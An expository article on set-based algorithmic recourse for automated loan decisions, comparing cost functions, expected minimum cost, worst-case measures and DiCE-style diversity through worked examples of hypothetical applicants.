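# Set-based recourse: offering a few counterfactuals so that at least one suits the user

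## Recourse when the user's costs are unknown

Algorithmic recourse means the changes a person could make to turn an unfavourable automated decision into a favourable one. It applies wherever a statistical model uses features such as income, debt and years in the current job to decide who gets a loan, a job interview, insurance or a public service. After refusing a loan, a lender can work out which changes would lead its model to approve the applicant, but it usually has no idea how hard each change would be for that person. One way to address this is set-based recourse, in which the lender shows a few options together, chosen so that at least one should suit the applicant.

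Lenders in the United States already have to explain refusals. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, describe the usual notice, which lists up to four reasons, such as too little income for the amount requested, often without indicating how much more income would be enough. A counterfactual is more exact because it is an altered version of the person's data that the model would decide favourably. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of someone on £30,000 a year who is refused a loan and learns that £45,000 would have been enough.

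Read as advice, a counterfactual is an option for recourse, and a person often has several. Take an applicant whose record shows part-time work, a sizeable debt and an unfinished qualification. The lender's model refuses her a loan. Suppose that any one of four changes would bring an approval:

- **A:** she works more hours.
- **B:** she pays down her debt.
- **C:** she finishes the qualification.
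- **D:** she does a little of each, with a few more hours, a smaller repayment and a short course.

### Valid and actionable options

An option is valid if the model approves the altered record. Checking this takes one run of the model, and A to D all pass. But the check covers only the current model. Lenders routinely retrain credit models, as Barocas and colleagues point out, so an applicant who spends a year on C may return to a different model. The result also holds only if the features that the option doesn't change stay the same. Someone who takes a better-paid job to raise her income resets her length of employment, and she may still be rejected if the model uses that feature too.

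A valid counterfactual can still be useless to the user. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and entrance-exam scores, then searched for the smallest change that would bring each student's predicted grade to the average. For both Black students among their five worked examples, the search returned a higher exam score and being white. This result is good evidence of bias in the model, but it is useless as advice because the students can't change their race.

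So an option also has to be actionable, which means that it changes only what this person can change, and only in a possible direction. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, sort features on this basis. Some are immutable. Others can change in only one direction, such as whether a person has a doctorate, which can be gained but not lost. This matters because a model can leave people with no actionable option. In one of their credit experiments, this happened because the model used a feature that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted on a loan, which nobody can undo. They suggest recording only recent defaults instead, so that a default stops counting against a person after enough time has passed.

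### Putting a number on effort

Actionability rules options out, but it does not rank what is left. For that one needs a cost function, a rule that gives the effort a particular person needs to reach each option. Yadav, Hase and Bansal (2021), in *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users with Uncertain Cost Functions*, build it up feature by feature:

cost(x, x′) = Σⱼ cⱼ(xⱼ, x′ⱼ)

Here x is the person's current record, x′ is the altered one, and cⱼ is the effort of moving feature j from its current value to its new one. Each cⱼ lies between 0 (no effort) and 1 (as hard as a change can be), or is infinite if the person cannot or will not make the change. A single infinite term makes the cost of the whole option infinite. Because cⱼ depends on the order of the two values, features that can change in only one direction need no extra rule. For example, gaining a qualification has a finite cost,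 while losing one has an infinite cost. The cost of D is the sum of the costs of a few more hours, a smaller repayment and a short course.

Adding up the parts is a simplification. Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, notes that a new job tends to bring a new salary without further effort, so a sum that includes both counts the same work twice. The sum can also be too low. Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, observe that a person may be able to make either of two changes but not both. Our applicant might manage extra hours or an evening course, but not have enough evenings for both.

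### One cost function for everybody

The formula leaves open whose efforts go into it. For years most researchers chose one set of costs and applied it to every user.

The simplest choice is distance: the nearer the altered record lies to the current one, the cheaper the option. Features come in different units, so a distance needs some exchange rate between a thousand dollars of income and a year in a job. Wachter and colleagues take theirs from the data:

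distance(x, x′) = Σⱼ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| / MADⱼ

MADⱼ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical gap between people's values on feature j and the median value. A change counts for less in a feature on which people differ widely. This weighting is convenient, but it doesn't reflect the effort a change would take. Barocas and colleagues imagine two competing lenders. In one lender's data, a year on the job is equivalent to $5,000 of annual income, and in the other's it is equivalent to $10,000. The two lenders could give the same applicant different advice, even though her circumstances are the same.

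A cruder rule counts how many features an option changes. Percentile shift is more refined, and measures a change by how many other people it would carry the applicant past. Ustun and colleagues propose two versions. For auditing a model they use the largest shift in any one feature, so that a cost of 0.25 means moving some feature by 25 percentiles. For lists of options they use a sum of logarithms, written here with absolute values because upward moves would otherwise come out negative:

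cost(x, x′) = Σⱼ | log( (1 − Qⱼ(x′ⱼ)) / (1 − Qⱼ(xⱼ)) ) |

Qⱼ(v) is the share of the population at or below the value v on feature j. Going from the 50th to the 55th percentile of income costs |log(0.45/0.50)|, about 0.11. Going from the 90th to the 95th is also a five-point move, but it costs |log(0.05/0.10)|, about 0.69. The logarithm reflects the assumption that moving up gets harder near the top.

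Measuring changes in percentiles fixes one problem with plain distance. Beretta gives the example of two people who are each told they need another $700 a month, one earning $8,000 and the other $1,200. Plain distance treats the two raises as equal, while percentile shift can treat them differently. However, percentile shift still treats moving down as equally difficult as moving up over the same range.

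These rules can also disagree about a single applicant. If we count changed features, D is the worst of the four options, because it changes three features while A, B and C change one each. If we use the largest percentile shift, D may well be the best, because it doesn't change any feature by much. By default, the percentile rules treat all features as equally hard to change. Ustun and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that an expert could reweight the features, but the expert's weights would still apply to everybody.

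### Two applicants with one record

Suppose that two people send the lender exactly the record described above. One has medical bills, which the form does not ask about, and cannot cut spending any further, so B is impossible but C may be manageable. The other has no time to study, so C is impossible but B may be fine.

Any cost function computed from the record alone must give these two people the same costs, and so the same recommendation. Better scaling will not help, because the difference between them is not in the data. Yetukuri, Hardy and Liu (2023) make the same point in *Towards User Guided Actionable Recourse* with a hypothetical Alice and Bob, who each want to borrow $1,940 over 18 months. Alice would rather find a co-applicant and shorten the loan to 8 months, while still borrowing almost the full amount. Bob would rather find a guarantor and borrow only $1,200 over 17 months.

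Limited evidence suggests that real people differ this much. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) showed 20 crowd workers rejected loan applications, each with two options, and asked which option was more acceptable. The workers chose the option nearer to the current record 63.81% of the time. The researchers had also set their own fixed weights for how hard each feature is to change, and the workers chose the option that was easier by those weights only 36.29% of the time, which is worse than chance. The study used only pairs on which the two rules disagreed, so the two figures nearly add up to 100 by construction, and 63.81% is not a general success rate for distance. The result does show that a sensible-looking set of shared weights can be a poor predictor of which option people prefer.

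Participants' reasons are more informative than the percentages. One ranked credit score as the second easiest of five features to change, and another ranked it the hardest. In a follow-up with 41 participants, Choudhury and colleagues fitted a model that gave each person their own feature weights and limits on acceptable changes. It predicted people's choices with 84.37% accuracy, and the gain came from dropping the shared cost function. However, the applications had only five features and were imaginary, so participants weren't judging effort they would actually have to make.

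### What a lender can do about it

The option that asks least of the user is to assume an average one. *Follow the Herd* (2026) is a recent and fairly sophisticated version. It infers cost from behaviour, on the principle that the steps people in a similar situation usually take next are the cheap ones:

cost(x′ given x) ∝ −log p(x′ given x)

If 40% of people with our applicant's record go on to work more hours and 5% finish a qualification, the costs of A and C are in the ratio 0.92 to 3.0. The user doesn't have to do anything, but the lender needs data on the same people over time, which many lenders will not have for the features that matter. Our two applicants also still get identical advice, now based on what the majority does.

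A lender could try to tell apart applicants with different costs by gathering more information about each, such as their health, family and plans to study. Barocas and colleagues see a paradox in invading people's privacy in order to respect their autonomy. They add that a lender, unlike a lawyer who learns such things about a client, has no duty to act in the person's interest.

Asking users about their costs is more direct. Yetukuri and colleagues have users score some features, rank others and set limits on how far each may change. Budde and colleagues let them mark features as impossible to change, then rank the rest or rate their difficulty. Users may not be able to give this information, however. *Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons* (2024) estimates numerical costs from questions about which of two features is easier to change, but notes that some of these questions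 have no sensible answer, such as when the pair is race and national origin. It proposes having people compare whole options instead. Using people's answers can also limit the advice they get. When Budde and colleagues took users' "impossible" features out of the search, some people could no longer get a valid option, and the remaining advice more often described records unlike those of real people. Still, of 40 people whom Yetukuri and colleagues surveyed, 60% preferred stating their preferences to receiving either a single option or several stock ones. The survey was small, but it counts against assuming that users want a ready-made list.

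With several options, the user can read a short list and recognise what she can do, which is easier than describing her life in advance. Wachter and colleagues suggested in 2017 that a range of counterfactuals would often help more than the single closest one. The range usually comes from making the options differ in their features. Ustun and colleagues find the option their method rates easiest, forbid that combination of features, and search again. One of their made-up lists offers a choice between going from five credit cards to three, cutting a debt from $3,250 to $1,000, and opening both a savings and a retirement account. This approach is attractive because it requires no theory of what users find hard, but it therefore does not check that the options are hard for different people.

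Yadav and colleagues treat the user's cost function as unknown. They assume a cost distribution, which specifies the plausible cost functions and how likely each is, and look for a set that contains a low-cost option for each plausible user. They measure success by the expected minimum cost, which is the cost of each user's lowest-cost option in the set, averaged over that distribution. The user only has to choose an option, as with any other short list, but the lender has to choose the cost distribution and search over whole sets of options.

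Every extra option also reveals a little more about the model. Barocas and colleagues warn that outsiders could eventually reconstruct a model from enough of them, and Ustun and colleagues mention a crowdsourced effort to reconstruct Germany's Schufa credit score. A lender therefore has its own reason to keep the list short, and it has to choose each option carefully. If it offers only two, B and C would suit both of our applicants, provided that the one with medical bills can find the time to study and the one without time can cut spending. The lender would not need to know which applicant it was writing to.

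## Judging a set by its cheapest option

B and C suit the two applicants described so far, but the lender can't assume that only those two kinds of people could have sent in this record. Suppose it regards six cost functions as plausible and equally likely. They are six guesses about one reader, but it is easier to picture them as six applicants with identical records:

| Option | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average |
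|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: more hours | .1 | .2 | .9 | .8 | .9 | .8 | .617 |
| B: less debt | .9 | .8 | .1 | .2 | 1.0 | .9 | .650 |
| C: qualification | .8 | .9 | .9 | .9 | .2 | .5 | .700 |
| D: a little of each | .5 | .5 | .5 | .5 | .6 | .6 | .533 |

Applicants 1 and 2 can easily take extra shifts. Applicants 3 and 4 have savings to put towards the debt but little spare time. Applicants 5 and 6 could study, but they have no spare money and would find longer hours hard. D is moderately hard for everyone.

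### Minimum cost and its average

A person who receives several options only has to carry out one of them. The minimum cost of a recourse set S is therefore the cost of its cheapest valid option under one cost function C:

minimum cost(S; C) = min cost_C(x, x′), taken over the valid options x′ in S

If the lender offers A and B, the minimum cost is .1 for applicant 1 and .9 for applicant 5. The expected minimum cost (EMC) averages this figure over the cost distribution, with p(C) as the probability of each cost function:

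EMC(S) = Σ_C p(C) × minimum cost(S; C)

A lower score is better. When there are too many cost functions to list, Yadav and colleagues average over a random sample of them. They sampled 1,000 cost functions in their main experiments.

For a single option, the EMC is the average in the last column, so D is the best choice at .533. The best pair is A and B, at .383, even though B has a worse average than either A or D. Pairing D with A, the option with the next best average, gives .417. The best three are A, B and C, at .217. Adding D to those three leaves the EMC unchanged, because none of the six applicants finds D cheapest.

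The result depends on taking the minimum before the average. If the lender averaged first and then took the better option, A and D together would score .533, the same as D alone, and no set would ever score better than its best single option. Taking the minimum first gives .417, which is .117 lower because the applicant can choose between the options knowing which column she is in, and the lender doesn't know this.

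### How the options divide the applicants

Each option in a set has a region, made up of the cost functions under which it is the cheapest one on offer. Apart from ties, every cost function falls into exactly one region, so the options divide the whole space between them. The EMC can then be written option by option:

EMC(S) = Σᵢ (probability of region i) × (average cost of option i within its region)

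When the lender offers A and B, four applicants take A, at an average cost of .5, and two take B, at an average of .15. The average over all six is 4/6 × .5 + 2/6 × .15 = .383. A suits applicants 5 and 6 badly, and they take it, at costs of .9 and .8, only because B would be even harder for them. A diagram by Yadav and colleagues shows the same situation, where there are too few options, so one has to cover two separate clusters of cost functions. If the lender adds C, applicants 5 and 6 switch to it, leaving A with only the two applicants it suits.

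With real cost distributions, the regions are continuous. Suppose that only hours and debt matter, and that a number w between 0 and 1 describes each person, with A costing w and B costing 1 − w. A mixed option costs .4 for everybody. If the lender offers all three, people with w below .4 take A, those above .6 take B, and those in between take the mixture. If w is uniformly distributed, the mixture is the best single option, with an EMC of .4 against .5 for A or B. The best pair is again A and B, with an EMC of .25. Adding the mixture as a third option lowers the EMC to .24, whereas D drops out of the larger sets in the main example because at least one of A, B and C costs less than D for every applicant.

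The EMC also depends on how the costs of different options vary together. Suppose the lender pairs A with a near-copy, such as the same extra hours at a different branch. Each applicant finds the two equally hard, so the EMC stays at .617. *Hitting the High Notes* (2020) studies the general problem of choosing a few uncertain quantities to maximise the expected value of the largest, as when a search engine returns several results and the reader uses the best one. It assumes that the quantities are independent. Under that assumption, the lender would have predicted an EMC of .447 for A and its copy, as if everyone who found the first hard had a fresh chance of finding the second easy. Options for recourse often share features or draw on the same time and money, so their costs have to be modelled jointly.

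### Average, worst case or threshold

The EMC is not the only way to score a set by its cheapest option. The lender could look at the worst-case cost, which is the highest minimum cost under any plausible cost function, or at coverage at a threshold, the share of cost functions whose minimum cost is below a stated level. It could also look at regret, which is how much more the best option in the set costs a user than the best option in the candidate pool, meaning all the valid, actionable options the lender could have offered:

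regret(S; C) = minimum cost(S; C) − minimum cost(pool; C)

Here are all six pairs, with A to D as the pool:

| Pair | EMC | Worst-case cost | Coverage at .3 | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | .383 | .9 | 4 of 6 | .7 |
| A and C | .450 | .9 | 3 of 6 | .8 |
| A and D | .417 | .6 | 2 of 6 | .4 |
| B and C | .433 | .8 | 3 of 6 | .7 |
| B and D | .417 | .6 | 2 of 6 | .4 |
| C and D | .450 | .5 | 1 of 6 | .4 |

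A and B are the best pair by EMC and by coverage at .3. C and D are the best by worst-case cost, but that pair ties for the worst EMC and has the lowest coverage.

The EMC has the advantage of using all the information in the table. It weights each applicant by her probability and counts every reduction in her cost in proportion to its size. But a set can have a good average and still do very little for some people, as the pair A and B does for applicants 5 and 6. The EMC also depends on probabilities that the lender may have largely guessed. If applicants 5 and 6 had a combined probability of a little over 39% instead of a third, and the others were still equally likely, the best pair by EMC would be B and C.

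Coverage fits a situation in which people either act on the advice or give up. If nobody will take on an option that costs more than .3, it makes no difference to applicant 5 whether her best one costs .6 or .9, and the lender should concentrate on the people it can bring under the line. The difficulty is knowing where the line is. At a threshold of .55, C and D cover all six applicants while A and B still cover only four, so the ranking reverses. The EMC avoids having to choose, because it is the area above the coverage curve:

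EMC(S) = ∫ (1 − coverage of S at t) dt, for t from 0 upwards

EMC adds up the share of people left uncovered at every threshold. Yadav and colleagues search for sets with a low EMC but judge them mainly by coverage at a cost of 1, because, they argue, lowering a user's cost implicitly raises the chance of satisfying her. That is true for one known cost function but can fail for an average over many, as the .55 threshold shows, so the set with the lowest EMC does not necessarily satisfy the most people.

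Worst-case cost, by contrast, provides a guarantee. If the applicant is any one of the six, C and D give her an option that costs no more than .5. Calculating worst-case cost requires a list of plausible applicants, but no probabilities. In *Robust Optimization of Recommendation Sets with the Maximin Utility Criterion*, a 2013 paper on recommending products, Viappiani and Kroer concede that choosing by the worst case is pessimistic and often inappropriate, but argue that it suits high-stakes decisions that call for the strongest guarantees.

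The drawback of worst-case cost is that it depends only on the worst-off applicant. Applicant 6 cannot do better than .5 with any of the four options, so .5 is the lowest worst-case cost that any set can reach. The set of C and D and the set of A, B and C both reach it, so they score equally, even though the larger set lowers the cost for applicants 1 to 4 from .5 to .1 or .2. One extreme case can even make the measure useless. If the lender adds a seventh applicant for whom every option costs .95, every set of two or more options has a worst-case cost of .95.

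Worst-case regret handles the seventh applicant better. No set could have helped her more, so her regret is zero and the comparison among the other six stands. The set of A, B and C has zero regret for every applicant, because each of the original six finds her cheapest option in it. Low regret does not mean low cost, though, since the seventh applicant has zero regret and still faces a high cost. Worst-case regret can also stay the same when a set improves. D on its own has a worst-case regret of .4, because applicants 1, 3 and 5 could each have had something .4 cheaper. Any second option helps only one of those three, so no pair does better than D alone. Average regret always ranks sets in the same order as the EMC, because it equals the EMC minus .217, the EMC of the whole pool.

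People often describe a recourse set as containing a good option for any plausible preference. Only the two worst-case measures test whether this holds for every such preference. Worst-case cost measures how hard the option is in itself, and worst-case regret measures how far it is from the best option that exists. A lender that minimises EMC can promise only a set that is good on average. Minimising EMC is still a sensible default when the lender has real evidence about how common different costs are, but the lender should also check the worst case before telling applicants that there is something for everyone.

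### Where the objective came from

The idea predates research on recourse. Price and Messinger (2005) proposed it for product recommendation in *Optimal Recommendation Sets*. They measured how much a user values each item, so their version takes a maximum where the EMC takes a minimum, and they called it maximization of expected max. The two are the same if value is the negative of cost. Price and Messinger reasoned that a system can leave any remaining uncertainty about preferences to the user, who can resolve it by choosing.

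Price and Messinger also proved that finding the best set is NP-complete when the preferences form a discrete distribution, as in the table of six applicants. No known method solves every large problem of this kind quickly. With 100 candidates, there are about 75 million sets of five. They suggested two fast approximations and compared them with listing the individually best items. As they expected, the approximations did better. They were more surprised that the approximations also came very close to the best possible set.

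Viappiani and Boutilier then worked out both an average and a worst-case version, again for recommending products. The average version, which they published in 2010 in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, is the expected utility of selection, where utility means how much the user values an item. Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, write it region by region:

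EUS(S) = Σᵢ P(user picks option i) × E[utility of option i, given that she picks it]

This is the same breakdown as the one above for A and B, but it also allows for users who pick the wrong item. The worst-case version, setwise max regret, works like a game in three moves. The system chooses the set, an adversary chooses the user's preferences to make the set look as bad as possible, and then the user chooses from the set. Because the user moves last, she can respond to whatever preferences the adversary has given her. Both versions also help a system choose which questions to ask, since Viappiani and Boutilier proved that, under fairly general conditions, the best set to recommend is also the best set to ask about.

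Yadav and colleagues introduced the objective to recourse in 2021, calling it EMC. They cite neither Price and Messinger nor Viappiani and Boutilier, so they probably arrived at it independently. The published version, *INSPIRE* (Yadav, Hase and Bansal, 2024), keeps the objective but puts more weight on which features people are willing to act on. It also describes the aim more plainly, as giving the user at least one solution she would be comfortable adopting. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (De Toni et al., 2024) applied the older line of work to recourse the same year, using the expected utility of selection to decide what to ask users about their costs.

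### Users who do not take the cheapest option

All these calculations assume that the user finds her cheapest option and takes it. Yadav and colleagues justify this by saying that a rational user will do so. They acknowledge that people may struggle to put numbers on their costs, but the formula requires only that the user can tell which option on the list is easiest for her.

Even choosing from a few options can be difficult. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, point to behavioural economics research suggesting that people partly construct their preferences while deciding. An applicant who has never taken an evening course may not know whether it would cost her .2 or .9. She might choose the course and find out only in the third week, after turning down the extra shifts she could have taken instead.

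The table gives an idea of how much this matters if we assume that an applicant with two options picks the harder one with some fixed probability, regardless of how much harder it is. The expected cost of offering A and B then rises quickly with that probability, because the wrong choice is very bad for most applicants. If people choose wrongly more than about 18% of the time, A and B have a higher expected cost than A paired with D, the compromise option that dropped out when people chose perfectly. Above about 37%, the lender does best to offer D alone.

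A fixed error rate is probably too harsh, since people are less likely to confuse an easy option with a nearly impossible one than to confuse two that are similar. Viappiani and Boutilier also consider a logistic model, which has this property. In terms of cost it is:

P(user picks option i) = exp(−γ costᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−γ costⱼ)

The larger γ is, the more reliably people pick the cheapest option. With γ at 5, applicants offered A and B choose wrongly about 15% of the time, but most of the mistakes come from applicants 5 and 6, for whom the two options differ by only .1. The expected cost is .410, against .469 for A and D, so A and B remain the better pair. Viappiani and Boutilier likewise found that the loss from logistic errors was small in practice for their own problem. So assuming that people choose perfectly causes little error if they mostly confuse options that are similarly hard for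 them. It causes much more if they misread the letter or have no idea what an option would involve.

The lender may also be wrong about what is easy for people. Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse*, observe that researchers had not seriously benchmarked the field's popular cost functions, either computationally or with people. If the six columns are wrong, the lender may leave out the option that an applicant would have found easiest. She can still choose well among the options she is offered, but the lender's EMC no longer describes the effort she will have to make.

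### Options that do not work

An option for recourse works only if the lender's model approves the result, so the definition of minimum cost given above includes only valid options. The formula that Yadav and colleagues published in 2021 instead takes the minimum over the whole set. A separate condition requires at least one option in the set to be valid, but that option need not be the cheapest.

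This lets an invalid option lower a set's EMC. Suppose that option E is to work one extra hour a week, which costs everyone .05 and does not change the model's decision. The set of A and E satisfies the condition because A is valid. Its EMC by the printed formula is .05, far lower than that of any set in the example that contains only valid options. Yet anyone who follows E will be refused again, and A, the only option in the letter that works, has an average cost of .617. The applicant's current record is an even simpler case, since it costs nothing to reach and the model has already turned it down.

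The step-by-step search procedure in the same paper, as published, has no validity check either, and swaps options in and out on cost alone. The software must have done something more, or the search would have drifted towards tiny, useless changes. Of the options from the paper's main method, 97% were valid on US census data and 95% on criminal-justice records from Florida. Since each set had ten options, the census figure means about one invalid option for every three or four users. The formula for the measure of satisfied users has no validity condition, so if some of those invalid options were the cheapest in their sets, the reported results are somewhat too high. The error could well be larger for the method the paper compares most closely with its main one, because only 79% of that method's options were valid on the census data and 44% on the Florida records.

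The lender can easily fix this by running the model on every candidate and building sets only from those that pass, or by giving invalid options an infinite cost. The code for *INSPIRE* is public, so anyone reusing the method can check whether it does either before relying on the scores.

### Costs that are infinite

Infinite costs create another problem, because a single one makes the whole average infinite. Suppose applicants 5 and 6 can't do A or B. The pair A and B then has an infinite EMC, however easy it is for the other four. If someone can't do any of the four options, every set has an infinite EMC and the lender can't tell the sets apart by EMC.

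Yadav and colleagues draw a random subset of features that each simulated user is willing to change, and they give changes to any other feature an infinite cost. As a result, users often have no option with a finite cost. With their main method on the census data, this happened to about 24% of users, yet the reported average cost was .38. The average must have left those users out or given them some finite value. Another of their tables suggests that it left them out, since the average is blank for a method that gave nobody a usable option.

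Averaging cost only over the people a set helps can be badly misleading. In one comparison on the Florida data, FACE, a method that looks for options close to real people's records, had an average cost of .16, slightly better than the .18 for the main method of Yadav and colleagues. But FACE found a usable option for only 6.3% of users, against 87.9% for the other method. The same problem would arise in the loan example if A were impossible for applicants 3 to 6. Leaving them out would give A on its own an average of .15, lower than the EMC of any set in the original table.

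One way round this is to replace infinity with a finite penalty L, which stands for how bad it is to receive no usable option:

EMC(S) = (share helped) × (their average minimum cost) + (share not helped) × L

The choice of L then affects which set wins. If applicants 5 and 6 can't do A or B, the pair A and B remains the best as long as L is below .95. Above that, it loses to A and D, which tie with B and D. L has to be higher than any finite cost in the pool, or the lender would treat a hard but possible option as worse than no option. Setting L to 1, the highest finite cost of changing a single feature, is not enough, because an option that changes three features can cost up to 3.

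A lender that doesn't want to set a penalty can first find the sets that give a usable option to the most people, then choose the one with the lowest average cost for the people it helps. Coverage at a threshold needs no adjustment, since an infinite cost is above the threshold. Whichever method it uses, the lender can leave out anyone whom no option in the pool could help, because she affects every set equally. It should still report how many such people there are, since they have been refused a loan and no choice of set will get them one.

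## Why different features do not guarantee different costs

A lender can avoid guessing a cost distribution by offering options that lie far apart in the data or change different features, in the hope that one will suit the applicant. *DCFO* (2025), a method for explaining why a system flagged a record as an outlier, gives the usual argument that people's constraints and preferences vary, so a diverse set is more likely to contain something feasible. This is plausible, but it assumes that options that differ in the data also differ in the effort they require.

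### How DiCE scores a set

The best-known version of this rule is DiCE, short for Diverse Counterfactual Explanations, which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced. Researchers still use it: *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) includes it as a standard baseline, and *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) builds on its definition. DiCE looks for the set of k options with the lowest score:

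score = (1/k) Σᵢ loss(x′ᵢ) + (λ₁/k) Σᵢ d(x′ᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

The first term pushes the options towards being valid. Its loss is zero once the model's predicted probability of approval reaches about 73%. Mothilal and colleagues chose this form because pushing the probability to 100% would require needlessly large changes.

The second term is the average distance of the options from the current record. It weights numerical features as Wachter and colleagues do, and counts any change in a categorical feature as 1.

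The third term rewards diversity. K is a table of how similar the options are to one another:

Kᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + d(x′ᵢ, x′ⱼ))

Each option has a similarity of 1 to itself, and the similarity of two options falls towards 0 as they move apart. The determinant of K, det(K), reduces the table of similarities to a single number. For two options at distance d, it is 1 − 1/(1 + d)², which is 0 for identical options, .75 at a distance of 1 and .94 at a distance of 3, whatever the options cost.

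### An option that is different and useless

Suppose the lender finds a fifth valid option, in which the applicant moves to another region and starts a business there. This option is now E, replacing the invalid E from the previous section, and would cost .95 under all six cost functions. Suppose also that A, B and C are each .5 from the current record and 1 from one another, while E is 2.5 from the record and 3 from each of the others. The table uses the weights that Mothilal and colleagues settled on, λ₁ = .5 and λ₂ = 1, and sets the validity loss to zero.

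| Pair | Diversity | DiCE score (lower is better) | EMC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and a near-copy of A | about 0 | .25 | .617 |
| A and B | .75 | −.50 | .383 |
| A and C | .75 | −.50 | .450 |
| A and E | .94 | −.19 | .617 |

Replacing the near-copy with E raises diversity from about 0 to .94, the highest of any pair in the table. The EMC does not change, because all six applicants find A easier than E, so adding E helps none of them.

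The full DiCE score does better, and correctly ranks A and B above A and E. Two options that are far apart can't both be close to the current record, so their average distance from it is at least d/2. With the default weights, the best score that two options can reach is therefore

d/4 − (1 − 1/(1 + d)²)

which is lowest at d = 1. Beyond that point the distance penalty grows faster than the reward for diversity, so DiCE does not simply pick the most extreme options.

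But the score penalizes E only because E is far away. If E were as close to the record and to A as B is, A and E would also score −.50, the same as A and B. DiCE already gives A and B the same score as A and C, even though the two pairs have different EMCs. Changing the weights would not help, because no term in the score depends on what is hard for the applicant. Mothilal and colleagues chose the weights by checking the diversity and proximity of the resulting options. They also suggest letting users supply their own weights for each feature, which would bring costs back into the score.

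Options can differ and still share an obstacle, as one of Mothilal and colleagues' examples shows. A model predicted that a borrower from LendingClub, an online lender, would default. The four options vary in income, years of employment, length of credit history, home ownership and state of residence, but all four also raise the borrower's loan grade from D to A or B. LendingClub assigns that grade, so a borrower who can't get a better one can't use any of the options. Mothilal and colleagues expect users or experts to mark such features as fixed, which would deal with this case. It would not deal with two changes that a person can make in principle but lacks the time for, such as working longer hours and taking an evening course. In the loan example, applicants 3 and 4 find both A and C hard for this reason.

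### Diversity as the only goal

Yadav and colleagues tested these rival goals in 2021 by running a plain local search with four different scores. The search makes small changes to a set of counterfactuals and keeps the changes that improve the set's score. In the table, a simulated user is satisfied if their minimum cost is below 1. The last three columns run from 0 to 100, and higher numbers mean more diverse options, smaller changes and fewer changed features, respectively.

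| Search optimised for | Users satisfied | Users with any usable option | Average cost | Diversity | Proximity | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity | 0.0% | 7.6% | 2.393 | 53.3 | 50.8 | 35.6 |
| Proximity | 9.7% | 27.0% | 1.275 | 42.1 | 67.5 | 55.0 |
| Sparsity | 10.1% | 29.0% | 1.304 | 42.7 | 66.2 | 55.8 |
| EMC | 49.8% | 59.1% | .597 | 37.8 | 73.3 | 67.5 |

The search for diversity found the most diverse sets but satisfied none of the simulated users, probably because its options changed too many features. Its sparsity score of 35.6 means that the average option changed about 64% of the features, against about 33% for the EMC search. Each user refused to change some features, so an option that changed most features was very likely to include one that the user had ruled out. When Yadav and colleagues replaced the plain search for the EMC with a better one, the share of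 satisfied users rose to 68.8%, and diversity fell further, to 27.1.

The table is not a fair comparison, mainly because the test users' costs came from the same distribution that the EMC search had sampled, so it used information about the users that the other methods lacked. Yadav and colleagues also tested users whose costs followed a different formula, and satisfaction hardly changed. It fell by only about three percentage points for users who were willing to change unusual combinations of features. These results are encouraging, but the researchers still generated all the users' costs with variations of their own method.

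The results for proximity and sparsity also look too low. The EMC search scored higher on each of these measures than the search meant to maximise it. Those two searches therefore did not optimise well, and better ones might have satisfied considerably more than 10% of users. The diversity search doesn't have this problem, because it did reach the highest diversity score. But DiCE never maximises diversity alone, so the zero result for diversity is evidence against diversity as a goal in itself and doesn't measure how well DiCE performs.

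### What feature diversity is good for

Feature diversity needs no cost distribution, and it can also help people understand the model, which is a different purpose from recourse. In one example from Mothilal and colleagues, the model predicts that a defendant in Florida will reoffend, and one option changes only the defendant's race, from African-American to Caucasian. Like the counterfactuals for the Black law students, this option suggests possible bias but is useless as advice, and a method that minimised the EMC would leave it out.

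The evidence that diversity improves understanding in general is weaker. Mothilal and colleagues approximated a user's understanding with a simple program that used only the original record and a few counterfactuals to predict the model's decisions on nearby records. With four counterfactuals on US census data, the program scored .44 out of 1 for accuracy on the favourable class, against .19 for LIME, a standard explanation method. However, counterfactuals generated without the diversity term did about as well on most of the datasets, so the benefit seems to have come largely from having several examples.

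Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations*, reviewed 33 methods for producing several counterfactuals and examined what their diversity was for. They distinguish options that balance quality criteria differently, options with feature values that are far apart, and options that require different actions. Feature values that are far apart are the most common aim, shared by 24 of the 33 methods, including DiCE. Laugel and colleagues argue that this kind of diversity doesn't meet any need users have expressed. They see it as a substitute for different actions when nothing is known about the user, and as useful in its own right mainly for debugging a model.

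Laugel and colleagues are more favourable to options that require different actions, because the user can see how they differ and choose between them. This seems right, and it gives a lender without cost data a better rule than distance. The lender can offer more hours, a debt repayment and a qualification instead of three levels of income. The rule is still a guess about costs, as the example of longer hours and an evening course shows. Laugel and colleagues based their argument on an analysis of the methods and left testing with users for later work.

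### Keeping diverse options realistic

Pushing options apart can also produce records that resemble nobody. *Feasible Recourse Plan via Diverse Interpolation* (Nguyen, Bui and Nguyen, 2023) gives the example of advice to earn 10,000 in a job that pays 1,000 on average. Its method picks a few real people whom the model approves and who are close to the applicant but different from one another. It then follows a path from the applicant towards each person and stops at the first point that the model approves. If some changes are impossible, the path runs through other real records, using only steps that a person could take.

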